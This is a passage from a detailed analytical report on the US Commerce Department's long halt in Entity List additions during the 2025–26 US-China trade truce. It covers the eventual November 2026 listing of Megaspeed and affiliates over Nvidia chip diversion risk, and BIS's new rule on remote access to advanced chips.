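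Those numbers work out to about $370 a share, but Nvidia was trading at around $140 in February 2025. Either the number of shares is too low or the value is too high, perhaps because one of them includes options. Even at the market price, 3.5 million shares would have been worth about $490 million.

A bigger problem for the theory than its arithmetic is that investors would probably have cared little about the listing of a former customer that had only ever made up a small share of Nvidia's sales. News of the affair was a much greater threat to the share price, and Commerce could have listed Megaspeed without mentioning the affair. Cantor also still held hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares when the affair became public, as the Democrats themselves say, whereas someone trading on advance knowledge of it would have wanted to sell before then.

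Commerce says that Lutnick divested and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor calls the claims inaccurate, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026). Commerce's reply is only partly reassuring, since a father may care about his children's money as much as his own. But the Democrats offer no evidence that the shares influenced Lutnick's decision. They raise the possibility as a question to be answered if the press reports prove accurate.

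### The rivalry with Bessent, and Trump's support

The rivalry between Bessent and Lutnick explains the publicity better than it explains the delay. Lutnick may well have enjoyed refusing Bessent, who became Treasury Secretary when Lutnick wanted the job, but a personal feud doesn't explain why he resisted Rubio and Hegseth as well. The rivalry is also a reason to treat Bessent's account with caution, particularly because he was speaking on television just as Lutnick's job seemed to be in danger.

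On 13 November Rogelberg relayed a Reuters report that senior White House officials were weighing whether to remove Lutnick. Trump kept him, and by 17 November the news service that published 黃's article had run a headline saying Trump would not replace him. The same day, in the joint statement, the two departments credited the Megaspeed investigation to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick".

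Trump's support for Lutnick is hard to reconcile with the story that he approved action three times and that Lutnick ignored him. According to EconoTimes, Trump also had the same intelligence, because Rubio had handed him the memo in person aboard Air Force One. A president whose cabinet secretary had defied him for six months over espionage would normally be furious. Trump may have felt that his instructions had been looser than Axios's sources remembered, or he may have shared some of Lutnick's worries about China before the summit. Or he may not have wanted to give his critics a resignation during a scandal.

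### Records that could settle the question

Fear of a trade war is the best-supported of these explanations, because several news outlets attribute it to Lutnick and it would also explain why Commerce left the Chinese companies off the list. The published evidence can't rule out that Lutnick had other motives and used the trade war as a convenient argument.

The minutes of the End-User Review Committee would be the most useful evidence. They would show when somebody proposed Megaspeed, how Commerce voted, and what reason its representative gave at the time, before the scandal. A written request from the Justice Department to hold off would almost be enough by itself to make credible the argument that Commerce waited because of the criminal case. Dated drafts of the remote access rule would show whether anyone was working on it in May, and whose idea it was.

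Testing the suspicions about Nvidia would require different documents. Lutnick's and Kessler's calendars and messages would show whether the company ever raised Megaspeed with them, and whether it did so around May or August 2026, when Trump reportedly approved action. House Judiciary Committee Democrats have asked Cantor for its communications, including those with clients, about likely changes to export controls and about Megaspeed by name. If those messages show the firm's traders discussing a listing that only the government knew about, the family explanation would become much stronger. Evidence of ordinary selling on a schedule fixed in advance would nearly rule it out.

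## The halt in new listings during the trade truce with China

Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between 8 October 2025 and 23 November 2026, a gap of 411 days. If Lutnick was protecting Megaspeed by keeping it off the list, he was also protecting everyone else whom other departments wanted to add, from AI developers to dealers in drone parts. Megaspeed was probably not the only company that benefited from the delay, or even the most important one.

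### 411 days without an addition

The last additions before the gap, which were unrelated to AI, took effect on 8 October, only 26 days after the September rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 companies and three addresses for helping to supply Iran or armed groups that Iran supports. Fifteen of the companies, all listed under China, had helped to buy American electronics that later turned up in drones, including some flown by the Houthis in Yemen and by Hamas.

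BIS added entities to the list in December 2024 (*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024). It added another 82 in March 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The gap of about six months that followed was already fairly long.

| Date of additions | Number added | Of these, under China |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 82 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 32 | 23 |
| October 2025 | 29 | 19 |
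| November 2026 | 7 | 0 |

By June 2026, the Entity List had gone eight months without an addition. In Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest such stretch in more than a decade. The halt lasted another five months.

The Federal Register is the better source for checking the gap in new listings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) has no announcement of a new listing in 2026, but it also omits the Megaspeed listing, so it can't confirm the gap.

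The news page is more useful as a record of BIS's other work during the halt. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case. In July it relaxed the controls on the United Arab Emirates and announced that it would take over the licensing of exported gun silencers from the State Department. Jeffrey Kessler's staff may well have been overburdened, but the bureau had time to work on silencer licensing, so it could probably also have published some names for the Entity List.

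BIS also kept penalizing companies for violating older listings. In February, the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines through South Korea to a Chinese customer that Commerce had listed in 2020. The penalty was the second-highest in the bureau's history. In June, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates without licences.

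These cases depended on the customer's name having been published years earlier. An exporter who sold the same goods in 2026 to a company whose listing was still pending might have broken no rule, unless the goods needed a licence for another reason.

### The companies that Commerce did not publish

The committee that decides on listings kept working after the gap began. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that during 2025 it had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that Commerce had not published the names. One of the people said at least 75 were Chinese companies working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

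That backlog is nearly as large as the 143 additions that BIS published between March and October 2025. The committee seems to have kept approving names at roughly the usual rate while the Commerce Department stopped publishing them.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get American chips illegally. If the official is right, DeepSeek was a customer in the kind of trade where Megaspeed is a suspected supplier.

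It is unclear whether the committee had approved every company in the Reuters story. A third source described dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to universities in China, but said only that officials had identified them as security risks in 2025. The source also said officials had selected makers of military drones and robot dogs as "potential" targets. Several other Chinese companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025.

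One source made a good argument for publishing the obscure names first. American suppliers have all heard of DeepSeek and can decide to be careful, but they may not know what a small parts dealer really does unless the government tells them.

It is also possible that Megaspeed was itself in the backlog. Reuters did not publish a full list of the companies, and its sources did not say that all of them were Chinese. But nobody has reported that the committee approved listing Megaspeed in 2025, and none of the officials who attacked Lutnick in November mentioned such a decision, though it would have strengthened their case.

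Reuters gave fear of a quarrel with Beijing as the main reason for the halt. Several of its sources said Kessler had been trying to avoid listing Chinese parties since late 2025 because he thought it would escalate tensions. Lutnick's reported warning about Megaspeed was much the same, but the Reuters report dates from June, five months before the Nvidia scandal. Its sources had less reason then to shape their story around Lutnick or Megaspeed, so the report is better evidence of a general policy than anything officials told the press in November.

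Reuters also suggested a less deliberate cause, describing a bureau that struggled to issue new rules of any kind. Early in 2025, BIS had promised to replace a Biden-era rule on global access to American AI chips, but by June 2026 it had published no replacement and was not enforcing the old rule. BIS did issue other rules, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but its difficulty making decisions may have made the department more willing to delay them for diplomatic reasons.

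BIS did not directly answer Reuters's questions about the missing updates, but said it used its many tools, "including the Entity List", every day. That may be true of the thousands of existing entries, but the list had gained no names since October. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, thought the lack of listings showed that trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool.

Asked on 17 June about the report, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated China's opposition to the Entity List and told the United States to stop "weaponizing" trade, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party. The Chinese government did not say that Washington had promised anything. The newspaper also quoted the view that a pause would be "a positive signal" if the report was true.

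The 23 November listing did not clear the backlog. Neither DeepSeek nor CXMT is among the seven names Bot Mutiny reported from the rule, and there is no sign that Commerce had listed either company by early December 2026.

### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the trade truce in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. The American account of it is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Its main suspensions were these:

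| Government | What it agreed to suspend |
|---|---|
| China | Its wide export controls on rare earths, announced on 9 October 2025 |
| China | Retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 |
| China | Other retaliation, including its blacklisting of certain American companies |
| United States | Tariffs on Chinese goods above a 10 per cent "reciprocal" rate |
| United States | The Affiliates Rule |
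| United States | Measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries |

China also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, and to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium and some other materials. The United States cut its separate fentanyl tariff by ten percentage points.

Rare earths are metals used in products such as magnets and motors, and American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers depend on Chinese supplies. China first restricted some of them in April 2025. In October it greatly widened the restrictions and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It then paused the October measures for a year.

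Access to rare earths was therefore the most valuable concession Beijing could withdraw. It had only suspended its controls, so it could have restored them by letting the suspension lapse, without writing a new rule.

The terms published by the White House do not limit new additions to the Entity List. They are specific about other matters, including chicken and sorghum, but the only export control measure listed among the American concessions is the Affiliates Rule. China did make a promise about its own blacklists. If Washington also agreed to stop listing companies, that promise was left out of the published terms.

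The two governments may still have had an unwritten understanding, which the White House account would be unlikely to mention. Or perhaps nobody promised anything, and Commerce officials decided for themselves what Beijing would tolerate. The difference matters for judging the department, because officials could hardly have published the names on their own authority if the president had promised not to, but if they were only guessing, they could have tried a small listing to see how Beijing reacted.

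Both governments kept adding each other's companies to government lists during the truce. On 8 June 2026, the Defense Department added more than 60 companies to its list of Chinese military companies, bringing the total to 188, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). The list includes CXMT. The same month, China added ten American entities, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, to its export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). China cited national security and non-proliferation, so its additions may have been unrelated to the Pentagon's list.

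Neither of these steps ended the truce. On 23 September Scott Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed to extend it from November until 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that any new listing would have brought back the rare earth controls. But the Pentagon's list mainly restricts whom the American military may buy from. The Entity List cuts Chinese companies off from American technology, and Beijing may reasonably care much more about that.

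More was also at stake by the autumn than in June. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that the two governments proposed a $60 billion package of tariff cuts after Xi's visit to Washington in September, but had not finalised it when China announced its side of the extension on 9 November. China kept its measures against 27 American companies suspended, but only until January. Commerce listed Megaspeed 48 days before that suspension was due to end.

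### The Affiliates Rule and its two suspensions

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of the United States giving up an export control for the truce. BIS announced the rule on 29 September 2025 and published it the next day. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own at least half of.

The rule counts listed owners' shares together, so it covers a business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. An exporter who cannot work out the ownership has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping, unless an exception applies. Earlier that September, Kharon had estimated that a rule like this could cover thousands of companies in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most of the companies it identified were in China or Russia.

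China announced its wider rare earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule came out. The United States had also added 19 more Chinese entries to the Entity List the day before the announcement, though controls on that scale almost certainly took longer than a day to draft. The timing does not prove that the rule provoked the controls, but Bessent connected the two when he described the deal on Fox Business. According to Kharon, he said the United States was suspending the rule for a year "in return for" the suspension of China's rare earth licensing.

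This exchange may help explain the halt. Within six weeks, officials at BIS had seen their largest expansion of the Entity List come into force and then disappear in a bargain over rare earths. They could easily have concluded that the White House did not want more trouble from the list, even if nobody told them to stop using it.

The exchange also makes Bessent's criticism of Commerce a little awkward. He negotiated the truce and defended giving up the Affiliates Rule, which covered thousands of companies, and a year later he complained that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed. He could answer that he got something valuable for the rule, while Commerce was getting nothing for leaving Megaspeed off the list. That answer is fair if the truce did not depend on Commerce's restraint, but the published terms don't show whether it did.

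The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. On the same day, perhaps by coincidence, it also published removals from the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) says that BIS removed one Chinese entity, and six aliases of another, after a review and promises of better compliance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 to match the longer truce. Kessler signed the extension, and the government filed it at 4:15 pm on 5 November, less than an hour before the reported argument in the Oval Office.

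This two-month extension is separate from the two-month delay that the Financial Times reported on 10 November, the day after BIS published the extension. The extension is a public rule about subsidiaries of companies already on the list, and it runs from November to January. The Financial Times cited an anonymous source who said Commerce had been putting off new listings since about September.

The truce might explain why that source started counting in September, eleven months after the halt began. Xi came to Washington late that month, and officials waiting to publish names may have learned then that they would have to wait for another summit. This is a guess, but it fits the dates.

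Unless BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule again, the rule will come back into force in January and cover any company at least half owned by the Megaspeed companies now on the list.

### Whether Megaspeed was a special case

From October 2025 onwards, the general halt is enough to explain why Megaspeed was not on the list. During that time, Commerce published no rule that added other companies but left out Megaspeed. DeepSeek was also missing from the list in January 2026.

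The halt cannot explain why Commerce did not list Megaspeed in the months before it began. Commerce inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and made two sets of additions to the Entity List that autumn, which included a company in Singapore but not Megaspeed. However, there is no report of anyone pressing Commerce to act against Megaspeed until about that time, and the department's investigators were still working on the case. Without better evidence, it would be unfair to count this period as part of the delay.

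Kessler's reported policy was to avoid listing Chinese parties, which would not obviously cover Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Officials worried about Beijing may have treated it as Chinese anyway because of its business with Alibaba, since they could expect Beijing to complain even without proof of Chinese ownership.

This does not account for companies from other countries, such as Turkey and Pakistan, which made up 48 of the 143 additions in March, September and October 2025. Perhaps BIS didn't want to split cases that, like the October rule, involved suppliers in several countries. Or the policy may have been broader than Reuters's sources knew.

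The lack of a confirmed official in charge of the list does not explain the halt well either. Trump withdrew his nominee for the post, Landon Heid, in September 2025, according to Kharon. BIS still published the September additions two days later and the October additions less than a month after that.

The way Megaspeed got onto the list was more unusual. All seven names are connected to the company. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes six as Megaspeed affiliates, and the seventh, Apex, was its customer. If Commerce had simply decided that the truce could survive new listings, the obvious next step would have been to publish the names that the committee had approved in 2025. Instead, it published the Megaspeed names after two weeks of front-page coverage of the company. The companies that allegedly supplied parts for the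 drones in Poland had no such publicity, and none was among the seven.

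## The November 2026 listing and the new rule on remote access

The halt ended at 4:15 pm on Monday 23 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. A week earlier, BIS had filed a broader rule on advanced chips for data centres that serve Chinese customers. The listing drew more attention because of the Nvidia scandal, but the earlier rule affects far more companies. It also restricts renting out computing power to Chinese companies, the part of Megaspeed's business that had been largely legal.

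### The seven companies

BIS listed three companies under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the companies' aliases and addresses from the rule. BIS did not explain in the rule how the companies are connected. Liang (2026) identified most of the relationships in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

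| Listed under | Company | Connection to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | The company itself, formerly 7Road International |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Parent company |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Customer, owned by Alibaba |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd. | Subsidiary that bought most of the equipment |
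| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | Subsidiary with the same three addresses as Speedmatrix |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Subsidiary with an office next door to the other two |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Subsidiary in Bangkok |

The Malaysian companies are in Eko Galleria, a shopping complex in Johor, where MSFusion has unit B0341 and the other two share B0342. PT Megaspeed International is a slightly odd entry because "PT" is the prefix for Indonesian limited companies, but all three of its addresses are in Malaysia. BIS listed nothing under Indonesia, although Megaspeed's records describe a large project there.

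It is unclear who now owns Megaspeed, whose parent company is Swiftdata. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Alice Huang its controlling shareholder. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries a Reuters report and gives the sum in Singapore dollars, describes Megaspeed as "once controlled" by her. Megaspeed says she has left, but she may have kept her shares.

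The list also seems to leave out part of the group. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The November rule names at most four subsidiaries, so unless Megaspeed has closed or sold the rest, at least three are not on the list. The Affiliates Rule would cover them if BIS let it take effect again in January.

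### The stated ground

BIS gave one reason for listing all seven companies. According to Bot Mutiny, BIS saw a "significant risk" that they were already helping, or would start helping, to divert advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. BIS did not say any of them had diverted anything, and it named no shipment, chip model or illicit customer.

Liang also quotes a harsher-sounding sentence from the announcement, in which BIS said the US government had determined the companies "to be acting contrary to" American national security or foreign policy interests. The sentence adds little to the case against Megaspeed, even though it reads like a finding of wrongdoing on its own, because BIS puts much the same sentence in most of its listing rules, including ones where the specific reason is only a risk.

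BIS gave the same reason for listing every company, so it is also hard to tell what it thinks each one might do. Speedmatrix imported servers and could have shipped them on. Apex was a customer, and the public records do not show it handling hardware. BIS may have evidence that Apex did, or may have thought that a company that financed so many of the machines could one day ask for them.

Anyone supplying the seven companies needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule took effect on the day BIS filed it, two days before its official publication. 日本時事新聞 reported that goods already on their way under an actual order on 23 November could still be delivered on the old terms until 23 December. An order that had not left the warehouse needed a licence, even if the customer had paid for it.

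### Apex and Alibaba

Apex is a young company, like Megaspeed. It was incorporated in Singapore in July 2023, and its registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its South-East Asian shopping business. Liang traced Apex's ownership through a Cayman Islands company, Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, to Alibaba Group. BIS did not name Alibaba in the rule or list any other part of the group.

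Reuters previously reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to AsiaOne. In Megaspeed's records, the two multibillion-dollar entries for Apex are amendments to an existing agreement to supply computing power. A customer with such an agreement normally uses the machines over the internet and does not receive them. Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware reached China. The records also don't show whether Chinese companies used the computing power remotely.

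Apex also had a claim on some of the machines. Under an agreement of 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment, network equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security for its obligations. Cheong and Liang found that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The pledge makes commercial sense, since anyone who pays a new company billions of dollars in advance would want security. It also fits the theory that Alibaba's money paid for Megaspeed's chips.

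Culper Research, an American short-seller, had made that allegation in May 2026. It suggested that Alibaba gave the money to Apex, which may have passed much of it to Megaspeed. Culper had bet against Nvidia's stock, so it stood to gain from alarming investors. The pledge and the contract records have since made its account of the financing fairly plausible, but they do not show that anyone smuggled chips.

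The financing matters legally because Apex could not have bought the chips itself without the seller getting an export licence. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS repeated this in guidance that the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised in *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. Alibaba's incorporation in the Cayman Islands makes no difference, because the rule depends on where the parent has its headquarters.

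So Apex could rent a server in Johor but could not buy one without a licence. A customer who pays for most of a machine in advance, and can claim it if the deal fails, falls somewhere between a renter and a buyer. A defender of Megaspeed could compare that customer to a bank, which does not own a lorry it lends against. An investigator could reply that banks don't usually plan to use all the lorries they finance. If Megaspeed bought the servers on Alibaba's behalf, it may have broken the 2023 rules even if no chips left Malaysia.

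BIS seems inclined to take a broad view of the old rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that the bureau's new rule on remote access contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers. The argument that Megaspeed's rentals were legal is therefore somewhat weaker than it looked before November, though no court has accepted BIS's view.

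Alibaba called the listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips", and promised to "seek all legal avenues". But BIS did not allege that Apex had diverted chips. In the bureau's view, Apex could pose a risk even if it had no past violations.

To challenge Apex's listing in court, Alibaba would have to argue that BIS violated the constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, because Congress exempted listings from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies' decisions. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, argued that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, but in 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the company's listing. Alibaba could also ask the End-User Review Committee to remove Apex, but every department on the committee would have to agree.

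On 19 November The New York Times had reported on how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba called the report "groundless". The connection may explain why American officials would worry about Alibaba's rentals even if the chips never moved, though it does not show that the military used Megaspeed's servers.

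### How the remote access rule works

For years BIS treated renting out computing power as a service, outside the export rules. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it would have needed a licence to import.

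The new rule closes much of this gap, mainly by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. For export control purposes, the embargoed countries include China and Hong Kong.

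BIS measures the volume in total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, this is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A data centre exceeds the limit when it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to such companies. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. About 300 Blackwell chips of the kind used in GB200 racks would also reach it.

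That is a lot for a university but very little for a large AI developer. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and H200 servers usually hold eight chips each, so Speedmatrix's order for 2,248 servers is alone nearly 24 times the limit.

An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advised operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

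The licence requirement also applies after the chips are first sold. A data centre might buy them for a Japanese customer, lose the contract and offer the capacity to Alibaba. If that takes the data centre over the limit, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because BIS sets no minimum American share below which the server would be exempt.

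All of this depends on what the seller or operator knows about the final customer. BIS expects them to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller cannot safely avoid asking. Speedmatrix's suppliers would have had to ask who was going to use thousands of servers, and Apex's name would have led them to Alibaba.

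BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It said that these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception could be valuable to Alibaba, one of the world's largest online retailers. But a customer can use the same chips to run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, and the operator may not be able to tell which the customer is doing.

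Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to most operators, who need a steady supply of new chips, but much less of one to Megaspeed, which BIS put under a near-total restriction four days after the rule took effect.

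### The five countries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS said present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies to all customers except companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, which are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor for Malaysian customers therefore needs a licence, while an American competitor there could be exempt.

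The exemption for American companies applies only to the licence requirement for the five countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security included no such exemption in its summary of the restrictions on serving Chinese customers, so Oracle's reported deal to lease Nvidia chips to Tencent would probably need a licence.

| | Data centres with Chinese customers | The five countries | The seven listed companies |
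|---|---|---|---|
| When a seller needs a licence | The data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP | The chips are going to one of the countries | A listed company is a party to the deal |
| Goods covered | Advanced chips and computers containing them | Advanced chips and computers containing them | Everything subject to the EAR |
| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |
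| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems | American-owned companies | Almost none |

The Commerce Secretary may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Marco Rubio holds both jobs, so Lutnick would have to consult him either way. BIS also threatened measures against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

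The rule was an "interim final" one, which means that it took effect on publication, on 19 November, and BIS will consider comments received afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the TPP limit and how BIS adds up linked sites. Nobody could comment beforehand, so BIS may have to change some details once operators explain how their networks work.

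### Responses from companies and governments

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, responded at a news conference in Canberra the day after the listing. He said investigations into Megaspeed and discussions with the American authorities were continuing, and that he did not want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" around American controls, according to CNBC's report in Bot Mutiny. He had good reason to sound strict, because the new rule had just put Singapore among the five risky countries and Singapore's data centre industry depends on American chips.

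Malaysia has at least as much to lose, as most of Megaspeed's known capacity is there. The result of its trade ministry's inquiry into Speedmatrix could matter more than anything the government says about the listing, because Malaysian officials can enter the data centres and count the servers.

Megaspeed, which has denied wrongdoing, did not respond to Reuters's questions for the report of 1 December on its contracts.

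Nvidia said it was cooperating with the congressional investigations and had answered Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed. A spokesperson also told Reuters that Nvidia had no plans to sell to Aivres, one of Speedmatrix's main suppliers, and was finishing its checks on the firm. If Nvidia stops selling to Aivres, it will close an important route to its chips about a year and a half after it stopped selling to Megaspeed. The US government added Inspur, which has ownership ties to Aivres, to the Entity List in 2023.

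Bot Mutiny reported that at least one Nvidia shareholder has sued Jensen Huang and other officers and directors over statements connected with Megaspeed. The complaint contains only allegations. It concerns what Nvidia told investors, so even if the shareholder wins, the case might reveal little about where the chips are.

In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, called the remote access rule "an important step."

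### Why Commerce acted in November

BIS filed both rules within three weeks of Trump's reported approval on 5 November, and within 15 days of Nvidia's disclosure about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. The scandal probably forced Commerce to act, at least on the listing, but the evidence for this is mostly timing, and several things happened at once.

The remote access rule was certainly not a quick reaction to the scandal. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS had said in May 2025 that it would require additional licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Thailand because of known diversion. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations and formally repeals the Biden-era rule that BIS had promised to replace 18 months earlier, which officials could not have drafted in a week.

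The scandal may still be why the rule came out when it did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on a Sunday. Commerce's docket numbers normally begin with a date, and this rule's date is Monday 16 November, the day BIS filed it, whereas BIS filed its extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension nine days after the date in that rule's docket number. This is weak evidence that the rule was rushed at the end. The hurry may have come from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which BIS credited with writing the rule.

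The listing was a simpler document, and BIS had the staff to produce one. On 24 August 2026 it published one rule removing a Turkish company from the Entity List and another removing two addresses of a company in Hong Kong. Both changes needed a unanimous vote of the committee, so the committee and the rule-writers were both working that summer. This makes it harder to blame the long halt in additions on an overburdened bureau.

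BIS based the listing on the risk of diversion and did not accuse any of the seven listed entities of breaking the new remote access rule. The rule was four days old when BIS listed Megaspeed, and existing operators had until February to get their licences. BIS did mention Entity List designation in the rule as a possible penalty for foreigners who help to evade it, but it did not list Megaspeed on that ground.

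Trump's approval seems the most likely immediate cause of the listing. It came before the scandal broke, and the 18 days between approval and listing would be a reasonable interval if officials still had to agree on the names and draft the rule. But Axios's sources say he had also approved action in May and August, and no listing followed either time. By November, Lutnick was defending his job, Bessent had blamed Commerce on television, and several committees of Congress were demanding records. Those pressures may explain why Commerce acted on the third approval but not the first two.

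The summit with Xi could explain the exact day equally well. No government official has publicly said what changed, and the reported parts of the BIS rule do not include the date of the committee's decision.

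## What an earlier listing would have changed

Whether the delay mattered depends on how much restricted equipment Megaspeed got because of it. No published record shows it buying any in the six months before the listing. But in November 2025 Megaspeed imported about $787 million worth of Nvidia's best chips, and a listing a few weeks earlier could have stopped those imports.

### The November 2025 shipment

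Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed since June 2025. But Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and other middlemen, as Tom's Hardware points out, so Megaspeed could still try to buy from them. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

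The chips imported in November are probably the ones Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres in July, 249 modules for $804 million. If each module was a rack of 72 chips, Speedmatrix agreed to pay about $44,850 a chip. The November import works out at almost exactly the same price per chip and 98 per cent of the quantity. Aivres therefore seems to have delivered nearly the whole order, so adding the values of the order and the import would count the same chips twice.

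Megaspeed seems to have bought the 249 racks for Alibaba. Its $1.1 billion supplement with Apex promised 44,820 petaflops of extra computing capacity by the end of February 2026. That is exactly 180 petaflops per rack, which matches the capacity of one of these racks in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two deals are very likely related.

The match doesn't prove that the racks stayed in Malaysia, but Megaspeed had a paying customer waiting for them there. So a listing in early October 2025 might have kept nearly 18,000 of the best available chips from Alibaba without preventing any smuggling. An official who worries about China's total computing power would count that missed chance as a loss, though one who only wants to stop illegal shipments might not.

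A licence letter to Aivres would also have stopped this sale, and officials could have learned about the supplier from public reporting. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary got most of its first $2 billion or so of Nvidia products from the American branch of a sanctioned Chinese company.

According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop selling to Megaspeed and was told it did not. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. If that is true, the government passed up a chance to stop the sales at about the time the racks were arriving.

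### Three possible dates

Commerce could have listed Megaspeed on 8 October 2025, when it made its last additions before the halt. It could also have done so in late May 2026, after the intelligence memo, or in late September 2026, two months before it actually did.

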